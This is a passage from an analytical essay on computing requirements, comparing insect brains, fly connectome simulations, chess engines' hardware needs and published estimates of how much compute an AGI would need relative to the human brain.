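The fruit fly allows a different test because researchers have mapped its whole brain and do not need to guess at its connections. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models built before the full map covered only about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons, and many of their connections were inferred from the shapes of cells. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used the complete map to simulate the brain. They treated each neuron as an integrate-and-fire unit, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and adjusted only one number. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

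Running such a model takes little hardware. On an ordinary processor, standard software simulates the fly brain's roughly 140,000 neurons 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a larger network in real time on one cheap chip with user-configurable circuits. The network has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, though it fell behind when the input was very bright for a long time.

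These simulations put the mechanistic method into practice. Ye's network updates every neuron 10,000 times per second, and each update takes about ten simple operations, so the neurons need about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. Carlsmith's middle values for the same number of neurons and their 124 million synapses give 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the time step, because Carlsmith's figure allows about ten operations per neuron every millisecond, while Ye's chip performs them every tenth of a millisecond. A B200 card is 100,000 times faster than even the higher figure requires, so hardware no longer limits simulations of a fly's wiring at this level of detail.

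### From wiring to behaviour

In 2026, two groups connected whole nervous systems to simulated bodies to test whether the simulated wiring behaves like a fly.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used 172,433 neurons from a female fly and kept the parameters of the 2024 model. Their simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, it reached 18 per cent. When they switched off the senses and replayed the leg commands from a successful run, it reached 2 per cent. This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring can guide a fly to food.

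But two hand-written rules connected the network to the outside world. One compared the odour on the left and right and turned the body accordingly. The network supplied this rule with a single number that set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom bodies and set this number by hand, the fly approached odours again. They acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the wiring computes the turn.

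Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt their system in *The cyborg fly* and reached the same conclusion more directly. The intact fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources and the shuffled one 6.2. With the odour rule switched off, the intact fly reached only 1.9, no better than a random walk. When the number supplied by the network was held fixed, the intact, shuffled and damaged networks all reached 23 to 25. The navigation came from the rule, and the shuffled network had failed only because it supplied a smaller number.

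Muñoz Arias also tested the complete wiring of two flies, a female and a male, in bodies for walking and flying. The wiring alone produced some behaviours. The fly extended its proboscis when sugar touched its mouthparts, and its legs resisted when pushed. Both reflexes weakened or vanished when he shuffled the wiring in certain ways. But the wiring alone could not hold the body upright or coordinate six legs, so the fly tipped over. A free-flying body tilted past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. The fly flew only under a controller trained for flight and walked only under an engineered walking controller, though the simulated nervous system could steer it under both.

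The missing behaviour is probably due more to missing information than to a lack of computing power. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong they are. It also leaves out most electrical contacts and diffusing chemicals. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until they added an electrical connection by hand. A simulated odour also activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells in the mushroom bodies, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Weakening a single class of connections brought the figure roughly into the right range.

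The fly therefore resembles the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring has been known for much longer. It is a case of hardware overhang, in which existing computers would be fast enough for a task if someone knew the right software. Existing computers might still be too slow, because the missing details might need much more computation than the present model allows. But the model could need 100,000 times as much computation and one B200 would still be fast enough, at least for the arithmetic.

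### Insect wiring inside other programs

Some researchers use insect connectomes as parts of ordinary AI programs. This tests whether evolved wiring is good at general computation, but it provides little evidence about what an insect can do.

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network from the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept those connections fixed and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. The system recognised handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy and sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 58 per cent accuracy. A network of similar size with fixed random connections in the middle scored 97 and 52 per cent. The larva's wiring gave a small advantage, but most of the performance did not depend on it. For the digits, the trained input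 layer alone has about 337,000 weights (784 × 430), about five times the number of connections in the larva's brain.

The chess results are harder to interpret. One version of the system solved about 60 per cent of a set of chess puzzles after training on 10,000 games. A larger version with about 2 million parameters solved 91.7 per cent when it also searched six moves deep, counting each player's turn as a move. In both versions, a trained network summarised the position before passing it to the larva's wiring. Yu and colleagues did not report how the systems performed with the connectome removed or shuffled, and they compared the searching version with a larger network that did not search, so the results do not show that the connectome contributes to the system's play.

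A later experiment used a better control. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept the pattern of connections from an adult male fly but trained the strength of every connection. The network got 93 per cent of new addition problems right, against 68 per cent for shuffled versions with the same number of connections per neuron. On a simple language task, the scores were 62 and 44 per cent. This is decent evidence that the pattern helps a network learn, although the ability to add came from training.

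Without such a control, it is hard to tell whether a trained model's behavior owes anything to the wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the architecture of a controller for a simulated fly body. But other researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

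### Moravec's rating and real robots

Long before these maps existed, Moravec used his retina calculation to rate insects. At 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, a housefly with 100,000 neurons comes to 10^8 instructions per second, or 100 MIPS. His other ratings vary. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he called robots with 10 MIPS "barely insectlike", and in *Robots, After All* (2003) he considered personal computers, which by then ran at about 1,000 MIPS, "just a match for insect nervous systems". He rated 1 MIPS, which is all that most robots had until about 1990, below an insect. He compared a robot from 1980, which took five hours to cover 30 metres, to a slug.

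Moravec's rule gives 10^9 instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) for a honeybee with a million neurons, about a thirteenth of Shor's figure. It gives about a hundredth of what Ye's simulation needs for the fly's 166,700 neurons. Lower numbers make sense because his rule does not include the computation needed to simulate each cell. If he was right, a robot with 1,000 MIPS and good software should have been able to behave like a bee.

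Robots with that much computing power fell well short of a bee, which flies through cluttered surroundings, remembers where it found food and finds its way home. Commercial robots with 10 MIPS could follow a few chosen landmarks and got lost when someone moved a bar code. In the mid-1990s, experimental robots with 100 MIPS mapped office corridors and worked for days before becoming confused. At the first RoboCup, a robot football tournament in 1997, finding and pushing the ball was an achievement. By 2003 the best teams could block and sometimes pass, which Moravec considered the best example of insect-like behaviour in robots.

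Part of the explanation is that people hold robots to a higher standard. Moravec's customers expected at least six months without a failure, and they rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner. He pointed out that insects regularly take risks that kill them. But this does not explain why robots could do so much less than insects even when they worked. Either their software was poor or Moravec's rating was too low, and we cannot tell which from the robots of the time. Faster computers have since made the rating less important. By Shor's estimate, one B200 performs as many operations per second as 150,000 bee brains, so a robot connected to a data centre has ample computing power. The engineered controllers that Muñoz Arias used can already make a simulated fly's body walk and fly.

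Building a real machine of that size is much harder, because it has to lift its own sensors, computer and power supply. *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) describes a butterfly-sized flying robot with a soft actuator and flexible wings that can recover from collisions and even crushing, but it does not yet operate outside the laboratory. In November 2026, engineers at MIT presented a flying robot that carries its own sensors and computer. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026) reports that it no longer needs a motion-capture system in the laboratory to control its flight. It weighs 1.29 grams, over ten times as much as a honeybee (EconoTimes, *MIT Robot Flies With Onboard Sensors and Flight Control*, 2026). It hovered for ten seconds and flew between two points 30 centimetres apart, while a cable supplied its power.

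## How much hardware superhuman chess needs

Chess is a cleaner test than robotics of how little hardware a task needs, because good software clearly exists. Programs have outplayed the best humans for about two decades. In a 2018 interview, Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". He gave no calculation, and the remark was part of a larger point about how small a brain designed for science could be.

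"Smaller" could refer to computing speed or to size. A honeybee's brain performs about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s by the mechanistic method, with a range from 2 × 10^8 to 10^12. It has about a billion synapses, while a fruit fly's brain has 54.5 million to 130 million.

Elo points measure players' strength from their results against each other. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 per cent. The best humans are rated about 2,850. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish, the strongest engine, and 3,444 for its rival Leela Chess Zero, though these come from games between computers.

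### How a chess program chooses a move

Most chess programs, or engines, try each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then gives each position at that depth a score, roughly how many pawns ahead the computer is. The engine works backward from these scores, taking the highest wherever it is the computer's turn and the lowest wherever it is the opponent's. Claude Shannon outlined this design in 1949.

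Two refinements make the search practical. Once the engine has found one reply that shows a move is bad, it can skip the other replies, which lets it search about twice as deep if it tends to try the best moves first. It also follows captures beyond the normal depth, so that it doesn't stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. It then has to search two to four times as many positions, but in an early test this improved play as much as searching four moves deeper.

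AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source successor Leela use a neural network to pick out promising moves and estimate who will win. They examine far fewer positions than traditional engines, but each position takes much more arithmetic.

Stockfish did not use a neural network until version 12. The network's unusual design keeps evaluation fast. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the first layer is huge, but a move changes only part of its input, so the engine updates that layer's previous result and fully recalculates only the small layers. With the network, Stockfish can still search millions of positions per second.

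### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. According to the chips' designer, Hsu (1999), one processor searched the first four moves of each line, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips finished the last four. The machine sustained 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion for each move it played. A general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position as a chip did:

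200 million positions per second × 40,000 instructions = 8 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 8 million MIPS

Moravec rated Deep Blue lower, at 3 million MIPS. Both figures include the instructions a general-purpose computer would need to do the work of Deep Blue's special circuits. The general-purpose part of Deep Blue ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. If one instruction is roughly one FLOP, Deep Blue was as fast as 230 to 600 bee brains, so Christiano's claim would have looked badly wrong in 1997.

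Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. An earlier Deep Blue was level with him after four games, but he found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, the team worked on the machine's chess knowledge and left a possible two- to fourfold increase in speed unused. Deep Blue won, but AI Impacts points out that this did not prove it was the stronger player overall. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, no program passed the best human rating, Kasparov's 2,851, until Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006.

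### Slowing down a modern engine

In August 2020 a blogger called hippke tested how much less computing power a better program, Stockfish 8 from 2016, would need to play at Kasparov's level. By limiting the program's search and matching the results to older computers, hippke estimated that it would need about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a home computer processor available in 1994. That is about 1/44,000 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue.

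Christiano then offered prizes for further experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). In response, hippke rebuilt the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), starting from Stockfish 8's published rating of 3,302 points on a 2.4-gigahertz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That time limit allows 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search 17.5 million positions at 777,000 per second. hippke played the engine against a copy with half the thinking time, subtracted the difference in strength from the rating, and repeated the halving down to 4,300 positions per move.

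The last column of the table is calculated from hippke's figure of 6,200 positions per second for a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995.

| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Time per move on the Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 47 minutes |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 12 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 3 minutes |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 88 seconds |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 44 seconds |
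| 137,000 | 2,977 | 22 seconds |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 11 seconds |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 6 seconds |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 3 seconds |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 1.4 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 0.7 seconds |

A rating of 2,850 takes about 80,000 positions per move, one 500,000th of what Deep Blue searched. Extra speed raises the rating far more when the search is small. Halving the search from 8,500 positions lowers the rating by 335 points, while halving it from 17.5 million lowers it by only 14.

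Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, got a similar result with a newer engine and a different reference point, the older program Fruit 2.2.1. Fruit is rated 2,830 on the Swedish list, whose scale is based on hundreds of games between computers and people. In a project of more than 110,000 games, Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit. Fewer than 1,000 were enough to beat a good club player.

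Better software keeps lowering the requirement. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the same period, good home processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The games were very fast, and hippke only assumed that the result would hold for longer ones.

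### Time and memory

In the 2021 version of the experiment, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on the home computers of 1997, about ten years before the PC engines of the time did. The earlier version put the date at 1994.

The new date is probably too late. hippke assumed that a PC could search 200,000 positions per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022. Extending that trend backwards gives about 86,000 per second in 1997, almost exactly the number Stockfish needs per move. The date therefore seems to assume only one second per move. With 22.5 seconds per move, the 1995 Pentium would be fast enough. With three minutes, the pace of Deep Blue's match, a 386 from 1989 that searched 1,000 positions per second would also be fast enough.

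The figure of 68 MIPS also depends on thinking time. Nearly all the MIPS values in hippke's first experiment are the same numbers as the thousands of positions per move in the second, so one MIPS in effect stands for 1,000 positions per move. In benchmarks that hippke cited, a 150-megahertz Pentium searched about 20 positions per second for each MIPS, and a modern Ryzen about 47. At those rates, searching 80,000 positions takes roughly 75 to 180 MIPS with 22.5 seconds per move, but only 10 to 23 MIPS with three minutes. So 68 MIPS is reasonable for fairly quick games and more than enough for a world championship match.

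These benchmarks also imply 21,000 to 50,000 instructions per position, which agrees well with Hsu's 40,000 for Deep Blue.

Memory size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few points, according to hippke. Engines use memory to store positions they have already searched, and hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte for this in the first experiment. Almost no home computer had that much in 1994, and it is more than the 600 megabytes or so that a bee's synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each. Complete tables of endgames, which now fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 points, but the experiments with old and new versions of Stockfish did not use them.

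### Computer ratings and human opponents

Nobody in these experiments played the slowed-down engine against a grandmaster. The results depend on ratings from games between computers, which may not predict how an engine would do against people.

Matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences in strength, which probably makes the hardware requirement look too high. Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 ahead on a list with many engines. The slowest versions in hippke's table may therefore be underrated.

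In a forum discussion in January 2020, chess programmers disagreed about whether engines' ratings overstate or understate their strength against humans. Alayan, in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, reported that Stockfish 11, searching 120,000 positions per move, scored 54.5 per cent over 200 games against Gaviota 1.0, an engine rated 2,861. Gaviota had an average of ten seconds per move on a modern computer. One sceptic argued that computer ratings are inflated because the top programs gain so many points by beating weaker ones. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, thought the ratings were more likely to understate an engine's strength against people. Around 2000, older engines had done better against humans than their current ratings would suggest, even though those ratings were measured on much faster hardware.

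Kaufman also had some direct evidence from four games played a few years earlier, in which Komodo, running on one laptop core, beat Sergei Erenburg, a grandmaster rated just under 2,600, by 3.5 to 0.5. Komodo had one thirtieth of Erenburg's thinking time, but it had the advantage of playing White in every game. Its search was equivalent to examining about 60,000 positions per second for the normal thinking time. At 40,000 instructions per position, that is 2.4 × 10^9 instructions per second, or 2,400 MIPS. The score corresponds to a rating a little above 2,900, but four games are too few to establish a rating with any precision.

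Komodo won so easily that it could probably have won with less computing power. Kaufman guessed that Stockfish 11 would reach a rating of 2,600 at 5,000 positions per second. In Alayan's tests, tripling the search from 120,000 to 360,000 positions per move added 244 points. If tripling Stockfish 11's speed added as much, it would reach Kasparov's level at 15,000 positions per second, which would take 600 MIPS.

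### Comparing speed with a bee

We can test the claim about insects by comparing operations per second, counting one instruction as roughly one FLOP. The bee column divides the middle estimate for a bee, 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, by the engine's speed.

| Basis for the engine's requirement | Instructions per second | How many times faster a bee's brain is |
|---|---|---|
| hippke's 2020 estimate | 7 × 10^7 | about 200 |
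| Kaufman's guess, extended to Kasparov's level | 6 × 10^8 | about 20 |
| Komodo's speed against Erenburg | 2.4 × 10^9 | about 5 |

Christiano's claim holds in all three rows, and on hippke's figures the margin is wide enough to justify "very much smaller". The estimate for the bee is less certain than those for the chess engines. If the bee's brain performs only 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s, the low end of the range, it is just three times as fast as hippke's engine, and it is the smaller machine in the other two rows. At the high end, 10^12 FLOP/s, it is 14,000 times as fast as hippke's engine.

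Moravec's own scale gives a smaller margin. It puts a honeybee at 1,000 MIPS, which is 15 times hippke's figure for a chess program at Kasparov's level. Such a program needs about two-thirds of the 100 MIPS that the scale gives a housefly.

These figures are for matching Kasparov, while Christiano spoke of playing much better than a human. In hippke's table, reaching a rating of 3,205 takes about 13 times as many positions as reaching 2,850. In the middle case, that reduces the bee's advantage from 200 times to about 15 times.

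### Comparing size with a bee and a fly

Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so it has no natural parameter count to compare with a number of synapses. Comparing sizes requires engines that have networks, and the smallest of these are surprisingly small.

AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). At one parameter per synapse, that is less than 3 per cent of a bee's brain and about half the lower synapse count for a fruit fly. The network in Stockfish 17, from 2024, has tens of millions of parameters, which is also about the size of a fly's brain.

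Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used a much smaller network, with 6.32 million parameters. It reached a rating of 2,925 when it searched 1,000 positions per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Braun also trained a compressed version with 470,000 parameters, which reached 2,873 with 100,000 positions per move. A bee has about 2,000 times as many synapses as the compressed version has parameters, and a fly has over 100 times as many. The ratings are scaled to Meloni's curve for Stockfish 13, and each match had only 100 games, so the compressed network's slight lead over the best humans is within the error, but the larger network's lead is not.

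LLM-course's *Play Chess like a Honey Bee* is a similar challenge for students of language models. They must build a chess model with fewer than a million parameters, a limit chosen to match the number of neurons in a bee's brain. A limit based on the bee's synapses would be a thousand times higher. The goal is mainly to make legal moves rather than to play well.

A network that plays without search has to be much larger. Ruoss and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. *CHSM8* (2026) later rated it at 2,505 against a weakened Stockfish. Its rating therefore varies by almost 600 points depending on its opponents, and these results don't show that it would beat a world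 champion at normal speed. The network has about a quarter as many parameters as a bee has synapses, and at least twice as many as a fly has.

The parameter count also makes chess networks look too small in comparison with brains, because most of them apply the same parameters to each of the 64 squares, which a brain cannot do. Counting every multiplication separately gives a stricter comparison. The published counts come from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Both papers appear to count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so the number of FLOP is twice as high. Braun's counts below are the number of parameters times 64.

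| Network | Parameters | Multiply-and-add steps per position | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | 270 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2,299 against programs, without search |
| Leela's network in *Chessformer* | 191 million | 8 × 10^9 | 2,374 without search |
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 2 × 10^9 | 2,470 with 400 searches per move |
| Braun, main network | 6.32 million | 4 × 10^8 | 2,925 with 1,000 searches |
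| Braun, compressed network | 470,000 | 3 × 10^7 | 2,873 with 100,000 searches |

By this measure, AlphaZero's network is about twice the size of a bee's brain, with 2 billion connections compared with the bee's 1 billion synapses. Braun's main network is less than half the size of a bee's brain but several times the size of a fly's. Only the compressed network is smaller than both brains.

A small network also tends to need more search, which takes time. At three minutes per move, Braun's main network needs about 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s with 1,000 searches, a third of a bee's speed, and 35 times the bee's speed with 100,000 searches. The compressed network with 100,000 searches needs two or three times the bee's speed. So a single network can be both smaller and slower than a bee's brain while playing at about the level of the best humans. A network needs more than the bee's speed to play far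 above that level, but a handwritten engine like Stockfish 8 does not.

The strongest networks are even larger. The Leela network in *Chessformer* raised the full engine's rating by over 100 points. Leela later won several online tournaments with such networks, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

General-purpose language models are far less efficient at chess. GPT-3.5, which Monroe and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters, had a rating of 1,755 against programs in Ruoss and colleagues' study. It has over 300,000 times as many parameters as Braun's compressed network and is rated more than 1,000 points lower. *CHSM8* reports that C1-4B, a model trained to reason about chess problems in words, drew 12 and won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. Language models can also do many other things, and chess programs are small partly because they only play chess.

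### What training costs

Running a good chess network is cheap, but producing one takes far more computation. Braun's training run took 2.5 days on eight gaming graphics cards and cost $43.20 in rent. The network started from random parameters and played 3.25 million games against itself, with an estimated 100 billion searches. At 8 × 10^8 FLOP each, the searches come to:

10^11 searches × 8 × 10^8 FLOP = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

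This figure is slightly too high, because a smaller network played the early games and many searches reach positions that need no new calculation. Adjusting the parameters adds only a few per cent. The total equals the computation for 100 million moves at 1,000 searches each, which would take a computer with the speed of a bee's brain about 200 years. The rent also excludes the experiments Braun needed to find a good method.

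Ruoss and colleagues copied Stockfish instead of using self-play, but this also took a lot of computation. They had Stockfish evaluate 15 billion moves, which would have taken one processor 8,864 days, and trained their largest network on about 4 × 10^10 examples. The training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, over 60 times as much as Braun's run, counting six FLOP per parameter for each of the 79 tokens that describe a position and a move.

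Producing the training data takes the largest share of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers trained a 243-million-parameter network on eight data-centre cards, using 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. Each game had about 200 positions, and the earlier network, with roughly 100 million parameters, searched 600 positions for each move. Generating the games therefore took up to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice what GPT-3's training took by Cannell's estimate. The real figure is probably lower because engines reuse parts of earlier searches.

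Stockfish 8 had no neural network to train, but making it efficient enough to run on a 486 took far more computing power than a 486 could provide. Monroe and colleagues report that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

### Moravec's chess check

Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the human brain. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) thought it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Because Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal, he concluded that the match supported his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power.

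This was weak support even then, because nobody had measured how efficiently a brain plays chess. If Moravec had used Hsu's 8 million MIPS, the efficiency would have been about 1/12, which seems just as plausible. With hippke's 68 MIPS, it is about one in 1.5 million. Assuming an efficiency of 1/30 with that figure would put Kasparov's brain at only 2,000 MIPS, the same as two honeybees on Moravec's scale.

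The difficulty is that chess gives one equation with two unknowns:

computing power of the brain × its efficiency at chess = computing power of an equally strong program

Moravec assumed that the brain plays chess with an efficiency of 1/30 and used this to support his figure for the brain's computing power. Starting instead from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain gives an efficiency of about one in 15 million, which suggests that brains are very poorly suited to chess. Starting from an estimate for the brain seems better, because such estimates have at least some independent basis in synapse counts and the retina, while the 1/30 had none. On this approach, a chess program that needs less hardware lowers the calculated efficiency but gives no reason to lower the estimate for the brain.

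Moravec's own figures show how inefficient a brain can be at arithmetic. He estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second (a millionth of a MIPS), which is less than one hundred-trillionth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. Chess lies somewhere between arithmetic and vision, which brains do well. We can't tell where from Deep Blue, because much of its computing power made up for a search method that later programs improved enormously.

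## How far below or above the brain an AGI could be

An estimate of the brain's computing power becomes an estimate for AGI only after one more choice:

running compute of an AGI = FLOP/s of the brain × multiplier

A multiplier of 1 means that an AGI would need as much computing power as the brain. Published guesses range from a few billionths to about 100, partly because people define AGI differently and partly because some allow more time for improving the software once it works. The figures below use 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match its abilities.

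### Far below the brain

When Christiano compared chess programs with insect brains in 2018, he thought that cheap AIs at the level of crows could do a significant part of human intellectual work. He found it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete humans at both. He added that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better.

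Birds of the crow family have roughly one to two billion neurons, about a fiftieth as many as humans. If computing power scales with neurons, a crow-sized mind needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range for the human brain.

Evolution never selected any animal for doing science, so a designer who aimed at science might do much better with the same material. But neither crows nor chimpanzees do science, even though chimpanzee brains work much like ours and are about a third of the size. Language and culture explain some of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brain size may explain some of it too, and if so, a crow-sized mind would need a very different design to do science.

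Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes far lower guesses from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. A 286 executed one to three million instructions per second and a 1995 home computer about a hundred million, so the multipliers are a few billionths and a ten-millionth. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, similarly thought that computers had been fast enough for decades and that only the right programs were missing.

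Byrnes knew of no written justification for Yudkowsky's figures, and he relays an objection to the 286. A program that watches a video feed must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small 640 by 480 image has about 300,000 pixels, so ten frames per second at three operations per pixel take 9 million operations per second, several times what a 286 could manage. However, this only rules out an AGI that processes video on a 286, and blind scientists and programmers show that intellectual work doesn't require sight.

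Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but a 286 is probably too slow for that. Byrnes first estimated that an adult has learned 10 gigabytes of information, and later 100, which is about 600 and 6,000 times what a 286 can address. The 1995 computer has nearly the same problem, since it typically had no more than 16 megabytes of memory and a hard disk of about a gigabyte.

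Even if Yudkowsky is right, his figures are for the hardware an AGI might need after centuries of improvement, so they are little help in estimating what one would need in its first decade.

### One gaming computer

In January 2023, Byrnes estimated what hardware could run an AGI that matches von Neumann at science, three years after people widely know how to build one. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

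He chose this machine because of what it would mean for regulation. People had bought about 130,000 of the cards, apparently mostly for gaming at home, so governments could hardly control an AGI that ran on one. The same would be true if an AGI needed even less hardware, so he has little interest in arguing about the 286.

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit and expects an AGI to need somewhat less. Some people expect enormous savings because evolution hardly selected brains for programming or inventing technology. Byrnes doubts this because, when he reads a proposal for a better-designed mind, he usually concludes that the brain already works that way or has the better design. Leaving out smell and other functions that an AGI doesn't need would save perhaps a factor of two. Other people expect AI to remain much less efficient than the brain because evolution has filled the brain with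 finely tuned machinery. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error.

He thinks a bigger question is how well the brain's algorithm suits silicon chips. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals. Chips send signals far faster, so they might not need anything like it.

Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, compensate with brute force, and still not have found it a few years later. He ranks unknown problems next, followed by a mistake about memory. He thinks it unlikely that people will keep using a complicated algorithm when only a tiny part of it is needed. Cannell's criticism led him to lower his probabilities a little before publishing, and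 in June 2024 he stood by them.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the language models that AI companies now rely on as a brute-force workaround, which uses huge amounts of computation and engineering in place of a missing insight. He expects language models never to reach his bar for AGI, and gives the example of an AI that founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects a different, brain-like kind of AI to do this on something like one gaming graphics card, and even to learn from scratch on that card.

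His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, a fairly uniform sheet of tissue. The plan for the whole brain has to fit into a small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. This is a good argument that a general learning algorithm can be short. But a short program can still take an enormous amount of computation to run, so the claim about one gaming card depends on his estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

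Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. If he is wrong and systems descended from language models reach his bar for AGI first, the earliest AGI may need much more than a gaming PC. His hardware prediction could still come true a few years later, once people had found a more efficient algorithm.

### As much as a brain, or more

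Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on 10 watts. Disagreement over the post inspired a prize contest. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel calls the post's claims radical.

Much of the argument is about energy. Landauer's minimum applies to a switch that is wrong half the time, and a reliable switch needs around 50 times as much. Cannell allows about 10^-19 joules to move one bit along one nanometre of wire, which agrees well with measurements on real chips. He then applies this to the brain's nerve fibres, about a billion metres in total, each carrying around 10 bits per second:

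10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

Estimates of the energy the brain actually spends on such signals are within about a factor of ten of this figure. A similar calculation for the synapses, treating each event as an 8-bit multiplication, gives 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell thinks the brain's size and slowness are also sensible compromises. A brain a tenth as wide with the same power output would reach about 900 °C without active cooling. A brain-like machine that ran a million times faster, at a computer's clock speed, would use 10 megawatts.

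If Cannell is right, a machine that copies the brain's circuits can't use much less energy than the brain does. But an AGI could still need much less arithmetic if it used a different algorithm. To rule this out, he also has to show that the brain's algorithms are efficient, and he has less evidence for that. He points out that people recognise what they see in 0.1 to 1 second. A step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so there is time for only ten to a hundred steps in a row, and a much shorter procedure seems unlikely. He also notes that artificial networks trained on natural images develop features like those of the visual cortex. Because he regards the cortex as one general learning system, he takes efficiency in vision as evidence of efficiency throughout the cortex.

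The brain can take few steps in a row and still perform many in total, because billions of cells work at once. In his footnotes, Cannell also limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution. He calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the methods that people learn for discovering theories in physics or designing AI algorithms. These exceptions cover much of what people want an AGI to do.

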